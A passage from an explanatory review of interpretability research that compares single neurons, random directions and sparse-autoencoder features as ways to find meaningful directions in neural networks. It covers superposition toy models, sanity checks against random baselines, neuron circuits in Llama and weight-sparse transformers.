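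Activations tended to form distinct clusters arranged symmetrically around the axes when the network used the ordinary function, and to stay spread out when it used the other. Bird chose autoencoders because a classifier's output has one unit per class, which could impose axes on the layers below. The structure of the data can also produce clusters, so the evidence is that the pattern follows the axes and recurs across networks. Similar experiments with variants of ReLU supported the result.

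According to Bird, many of the clusters in his earlier experiments for *The Spotlight Resonance Method* also each represented one distinct thing. That would connect the geometry to interpretability, at least in small networks.

### Special but not necessarily meaningful

Kurtosis measures only how large coordinates are relative to one another. In the example above, a coordinate with the value 20 on every token would raise kurtosis to 74 but carry no information about the text. Kaul and colleagues suspect that real outliers are similarly uninformative, because the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input, and regard these outliers as a by-product of the optimizer. But a coordinate that is large on every input can still vary around its average in a way that carries information about the text.

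Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that the features a sparse autoencoder finds do align with outlier coordinates. *S2D* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views, arguing that the dominant directions in a model's weights carry meaning but that their extreme size is mostly an artefact of training.

The small advantages that de Varda's group found for the original axes, in recurrence and in correlation with linguistic properties, could come from a few outlier coordinates. In Elhage's model, outliers made up about 2% to 5% of the residual stream. If 3% of coordinates matched their counterparts in another model better than rotated axes do by, say, 0.6, and the rest matched no better, the average would rise by 0.018, close to the 0.02 that de Varda's group measured. Repeating their comparison without the outliers would show whether the remaining axes differ from random directions.

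## Features that lie along neither units nor random directions

Most of the experiments so far compare single units with random directions, as Szegedy and colleagues did. But a network may store its features along other directions, for instance by spreading each feature over a few units. An experimenter who tests only single units and random directions would miss these.

The leading explanation for such features is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has units. The features then can't each have their own unit, so their directions have to overlap.

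### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three features, A, B and C. It can point them at 45°, 165° and 285°, which spaces them evenly around a circle. When one feature is present, the activation vector has length 1 and points along that feature. Its value along any direction is the cosine of the angle between them:

| Direction | A (45°) | B (165°) | C (285°) |
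|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 (0°) | 0.71 | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Unit 2 (90°) | 0.71 | 0.26 | −0.97 |
| The 45° direction | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Unit 1 responds positively to A and C, and unit 2 to A and B, so both are polysemantic. The 45° direction responds positively only to A. Its values for B and C are negative, so a ReLU sets them to zero. The directions at 165° and 285° isolate B and C in the same way.

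This arrangement causes errors when features occur together. If A and B are both present, the activation vector is their sum, (−0.26, 0.97), and its projection onto each of their directions is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, their sum is zero, the same as when none are present.

Such errors matter little if the features are rare. Suppose each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. The squared error, summed over the three features, then averages 0.00015. If A and B each had their own unit and C were always estimated as its average, the error would be 0.0099, about 65 times as large. But if each feature were present half the time, the error would be 0.56 for the overlapping arrangement and 0.25 for the separate one.

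In this example, half of all random directions isolate a feature, because any direction within 30° of a feature responds positively to that feature alone. Neither unit isolates a feature, so the units are worse than random directions. This is peculiar to two dimensions. In a layer of 512 units, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with any given feature.

The result also depends on the features' orientation relative to the axes. If all three features were rotated 45° clockwise, A would lie along unit 1, unit 2 would respond positively only to B, and C would have no unit. Superposition always leaves some features without a unit of their own, but it doesn't necessarily make every unit polysemantic.

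### When features share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues used toy models to find out when training produces such overlaps. Each input x is a list of n made-up features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model has to compress the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

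Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The feature's direction is Wᵢ, a column of W. When features are very sparse, most of the loss comes from inputs with only one feature present. If that feature has the value 1, the loss over all such inputs is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The first sum shrinks as the model represents more features. The second is interference, the false signal that one feature produces along another's direction. In the example with three features, every Wⱼ·Wᵢ is −0.5, so if b is zero, ReLU removes all the interference. Without the final ReLU, negative interference would increase the loss as much as positive interference does, and representing more than m features would never lower the loss.

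With 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity:

- When every feature was always present, the five most important features each had a dimension of their own, and the model ignored the other 15.
- As features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The most important ones kept their own.
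- At high sparsity, all the features shared dimensions.

A feature can have its own dimension without having its own unit. No activation function acts on h, so the five features could lie along any five perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as pushing features away from the units, while a privileged basis pulls features towards them. They report that both monosemantic neurons, which respond to one feature, and polysemantic neurons, which respond to several, can form.

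If real layers behave similarly, important or frequent features should most often have their own units, while rare features share them. Gurnee's neurons for word pairs fit this prediction, since each responded to many unrelated phrases. But Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Preventing superposition may not be enough to make each unit respond to only one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a single neuron that is either on or off and has to help predict the next token. There are four equally likely contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on for only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly but must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for two contexts, the model always guesses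 between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. So training favours the neuron that responds to two contexts. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which eliminates superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder looks for the feature directions in a network that has already finished training. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

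c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc.

Here x is an activation vector, each row of M is a learned direction, and c gives the strength of each learned feature. The autoencoder adds up the directions, weighted by c, to rebuild x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ cᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which leaves most features at zero for any given input. Each row of M has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by lengthening the rows and shrinking c. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on 5 to 50 million activation vectors. Training took less than an hour on one graphics card and required no labels.

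The example with three features shows why the penalty favours their directions. To rebuild A, the vector (0.71, 0.71), from the two unit directions, the strengths must add up to 1.41. With the 45° direction they add up to 1. The preference can reverse if features often occur together. The strengths needed to rebuild A and B together add up to 2 along the feature directions, but only 1.22 along the axes. The method therefore assumes that features are sparse, and α controls how heavily sparsity is weighted. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as they changed α, which they took as some evidence that no single decomposition is correct.

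### Learned features in the residual stream

Cunningham and colleagues compared learned features with four other sets of directions in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers:

- the coordinates themselves (the natural basis)
- random directions
- the directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which capture the most variance
- the directions from independent component analysis (ICA), whose values are as far from normally distributed as possible.

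The residual stream has 512 coordinates, and the autoencoder learned twice as many features. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions of each kind per layer with Bills and colleagues' method, using GPT-3.5 to simulate the activations. The first five learned features in layer 1, in the dictionary's arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, averaging about 0.31. The feature that scored 0.55 responded to the letter W and words beginning with it.

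The learned features scored far higher than every alternative in the early layers. By layer 4, the second to last, ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the learned features had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may work less well late in the model, or that late features may be harder to explain from the text that activates them.

They found the residual stream's coordinates no more interpretable than random directions, as expected from the rotation argument. But a test on 150 coordinates per layer could easily miss an advantage as small as the one de Varda's group measured. One of the learned features read mainly from an outlier coordinate, which fits the early evidence that Caples and Neuhaus mention. So a few coordinates may lie close to learned features even if the typical coordinate is no better than a random direction.

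The scores used a mix of top and random passages, the sampling method that failed Oikarinen's checks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring on random passages alone. All the scores fell, but the learned features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in the early layers.

A second difference, in how often the directions are active, is harder to rule out. A learned feature is active only when the value along its direction passes a threshold. For random directions and coordinates, Cunningham and colleagues only replaced negative values with zero, so these were probably active on a large share of tokens. Rare activations may be easier to explain whatever the direction. Allowing only a few PCA or ICA directions to be active on each token explained only a small part of the gap, but they didn't run the same check on random directions.

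In the feed-forward layers, the autoencoders found many features that were more interpretable than the neurons, but many other learned features never became active. Except in the early layers, fewer than half the features in a dictionary twice the size of the layer might be active often enough to score. Even in the residual stream, the learned features missed some of the information the model uses. Replacing layer 2's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised perplexity from 25 to 40.

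### Blind ratings of neurons and learned features

Bricken and colleagues focused on the 512 feed-forward neurons of a one-layer transformer. These neurons used ReLU, so they had a privileged basis. The researchers trained autoencoders of different sizes on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They set aside 460 of its features that were never or almost never active.

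One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated neurons and features without knowing which was which. He rated how confident he was in his explanation, how well it matched the activations and the effect on the next token, and how specific it was. The team divided each neuron's or feature's range of activations into 11 equal intervals and had him rate the intervals separately, rather than showing him only the strongest examples. He rated 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features.

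The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The team also asked a language model to predict from the written explanations which tokens a neuron or feature makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

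The explanations fit the high-activation intervals better than the low-activation ones. This may be because the learned directions are slightly off, or because the features still respond to some unrelated things at low activation.

A feature can lie far from any neuron. One feature responded to DNA sequences, but the neuron with the most weight in its direction had no DNA among its top examples, and neither did the neuron whose activity correlated best with it. For a feature that responded to Hebrew, the best correlation with any neuron was 0.1. Both features recur by the test that Li and colleagues applied to units, since each had a counterpart in a second transformer with a correlation of 0.92.

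This is strong evidence that the learned features were easier to understand than the neurons in this layer. The ratings came from one member of the team, but the gap is too wide for small differences in judgement to explain. The layer may also have had to represent unusually many features per neuron, since it had 512 neurons and the model was trained on 100 billion tokens. Bricken and colleagues did not rate random directions, so their result doesn't show whether the neurons were privileged.

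The features also accounted for much of what the layer does. Replacing the layer's activations with activations rebuilt from the features kept 79% of its contribution to prediction. Using a dictionary of 131,072 features kept 94.5%.

### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Features could be easy to explain because of patterns in the text, not because of anything the model learned in training. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix and training an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

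In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia models of many sizes, using automated interpretability scores. In many settings, autoencoders trained on random transformers scored about as well as those trained on real ones. This doesn't contradict what Bricken's team saw, because a high average score can come from many simple features. A feature that responds to one token is very easy to explain, and even a random transformer passes along information about which token it received. Heap and colleagues therefore call for random baselines and for measures of how abstract a feature is.

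Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first used artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each vector from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features, and counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine with a learned direction was above 0.8. When all the features were equally common, one kind recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the best kind recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common features, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

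These autoencoders rebuilt the activations fairly well from largely wrong directions. The test was hard, with 32 times as many features as dimensions and no structure among the features, so we can't infer from it what share of a real model's features an autoencoder finds. But a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

They also tested autoencoders on the residual streams of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They kept some parts of the autoencoders random or nearly random and compared these baselines with fully trained versions:

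| Measure | Fully trained | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The interpretability score comes from a newer method, so it isn't comparable with the correlations that Cunningham's team reported.

The baselines in the table were only partly random, so the table doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones. In one baseline, the directions that rebuild the activations were random, but training still determined when each feature became active. In another, each direction could turn away from its random starting point until the cosine between the two fell to 0.8. Such a direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point. A fully random direction would typically have a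 cosine of about 0.02 with that feature, because Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 coordinates.

The third baseline is closest to the 2013 experiment. It used fixed random directions to read the activations, and learned only the threshold and the directions used to reconstruct the activations. Each feature was therefore active only at the far end of a random direction, where Szegedy and colleagues also looked for their top images. If similar texts lie close together in the residual stream, as the BERT results suggest, such a feature may often have a simple explanation.

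These results weaken the case for learned features, but they aren't evidence for single units, because neither Heap nor Korznikov compared feed-forward neurons with autoencoders.

### Counting the neurons behind a behaviour

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with learned features by counting how many of each are needed to account for a behaviour. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each. The task was subject-verb agreement. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and "has" to "have" after "The secretary near the cars".

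They first estimated how much each neuron contributes to this preference, then kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit. The same neuron at two different tokens counts twice. To test a circuit, they held everything outside it at its average value and measured the remaining preference m:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)).

Here "nothing" means that every neuron is held at its average. If the whole model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, the circuit alone 3.6 points above and the model with nothing intact 0, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the opposite test, holding the circuit at its average and leaving the rest intact. If the circuit contains everything that matters, this should remove the gap.

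Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because the baseline was the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output instead of the neurons. Arora and colleagues got a hundredfold reduction by switching to neurons, which closed most of the gap with autoencoder features.

They closed the rest of the gap by using RelP to estimate each neuron's contribution more accurately. The usual method averages gradients over several steps between two contrasting sentences, which can be noisy in deep models. RelP treats each non-linear step as a fixed multiplication for a given sentence, so it needs only a single pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from autoencoders trained on the feed-forward outputs needed about as many features to do equally well. They also tested larger and smaller Gemma 2 models, where neurons again needed far smaller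 circuits than output coordinates and came close to the autoencoder features.

So a behaviour can be traced using as few single neurons as learned features. The experiment doesn't directly compare single neurons with random mixtures of neurons, but the output coordinates are mixtures of neurons, and they did far worse. Mixing the neurons seems to lose the sparsity, although the output also has fewer coordinates than the layer has neurons.

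A neuron in a small circuit may not have one clear meaning. Neurons in this model can take negative as well as positive values, so each can carry two signals. One neuron for subject–verb agreement was negative on plural subjects in English and positive, less cleanly, on what seem to be plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Its automatically generated description mentions a single Portuguese word.

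In a second test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of a group changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron usually switched the answer from the capital to the state. That neuron has a clear causal role, but the 23 neurons were chosen for their descriptions, and the descriptions of the other 234 may be much less helpful. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

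### Training a model with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of searching for better directions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. They then removed as many units as possible while keeping performance on a set of simple tasks. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error. Removing only these circuits severely impaired performance on the tasks.

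A model that must keep most of its weights at zero can't use arbitrary axes even in the residual stream, which favors the stream's own coordinates. Rotating the stream by Q means replacing W_in with W_inQᵀ, which usually isn't sparse even when W_in is. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights also made the residual stream's activations sparser.

Bricken and colleagues had concluded that changing the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic. Their argument and experiments concerned models with few active neurons, while Gao and colleagues limited the number of connections. A small circuit also doesn't prove that each of its units has only one meaning, so both results can hold.

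*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models are interpretable on their own, which is not true of ordinary models. This work and Gao's show that training can make single units and weights much more useful, but they compare different models rather than different directions within one model, so they don't show how well features line up with units in a model trained the usual way. Gao and colleagues also trained linear maps, called bridges, between a sparse model and an existing dense one, so that one could help explain the other.

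### Whether to start with neurons

Anthropic's summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) describes learned features as "better units of analysis than individual neurons". But Arora and colleagues think it wise to learn as much as possible from neurons before turning to learned features. Neurons need no extra training and lose no information, whereas an autoencoder always leaves some of the activations unexplained. They ask that every new method for learning features be compared with neurons as a baseline.

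The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they use different measures. Bricken's team asked whether a person could describe a neuron over its whole range of activations, while Arora's team asked how few neurons account for one behaviour on one kind of sentence. A neuron that responds to academic citations, Korean text and plural nouns would fail the first test but could still belong to a small circuit for subject–verb agreement, since the sentences in the second test contain neither citations nor Korean.

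The models also differ. Bricken's had 512 neurons in its only layer, while Llama has 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. Llama's feed-forward layers are also gated, meaning they multiply two sets of values together, and Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a layer hold more features while keeping its activations sparse. Either difference could make single neurons more useful in Llama, but nobody has repeated Bricken's blind ratings on Llama with the same method.

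Neither side recommends analyzing single coordinates of an ordinary residual stream. Cunningham and colleagues found them no better than random directions, and Arora's argument covers only feed-forward neurons. The evidence for learned features in the stream is strongest in the early layers of a small model and nearly disappears in the last layer.

Useful neurons appear at every depth inside the feed-forward layers. In Arora's circuits for subject–verb agreement, neurons in the middle layers mostly tracked whether the noun was singular or plural, and neurons in the last few layers tracked the form of the upcoming verb. When the same researchers looked at the layers' outputs, the highest-ranked coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, so a search of the outputs alone could have missed the earlier step of tracking the noun's number.
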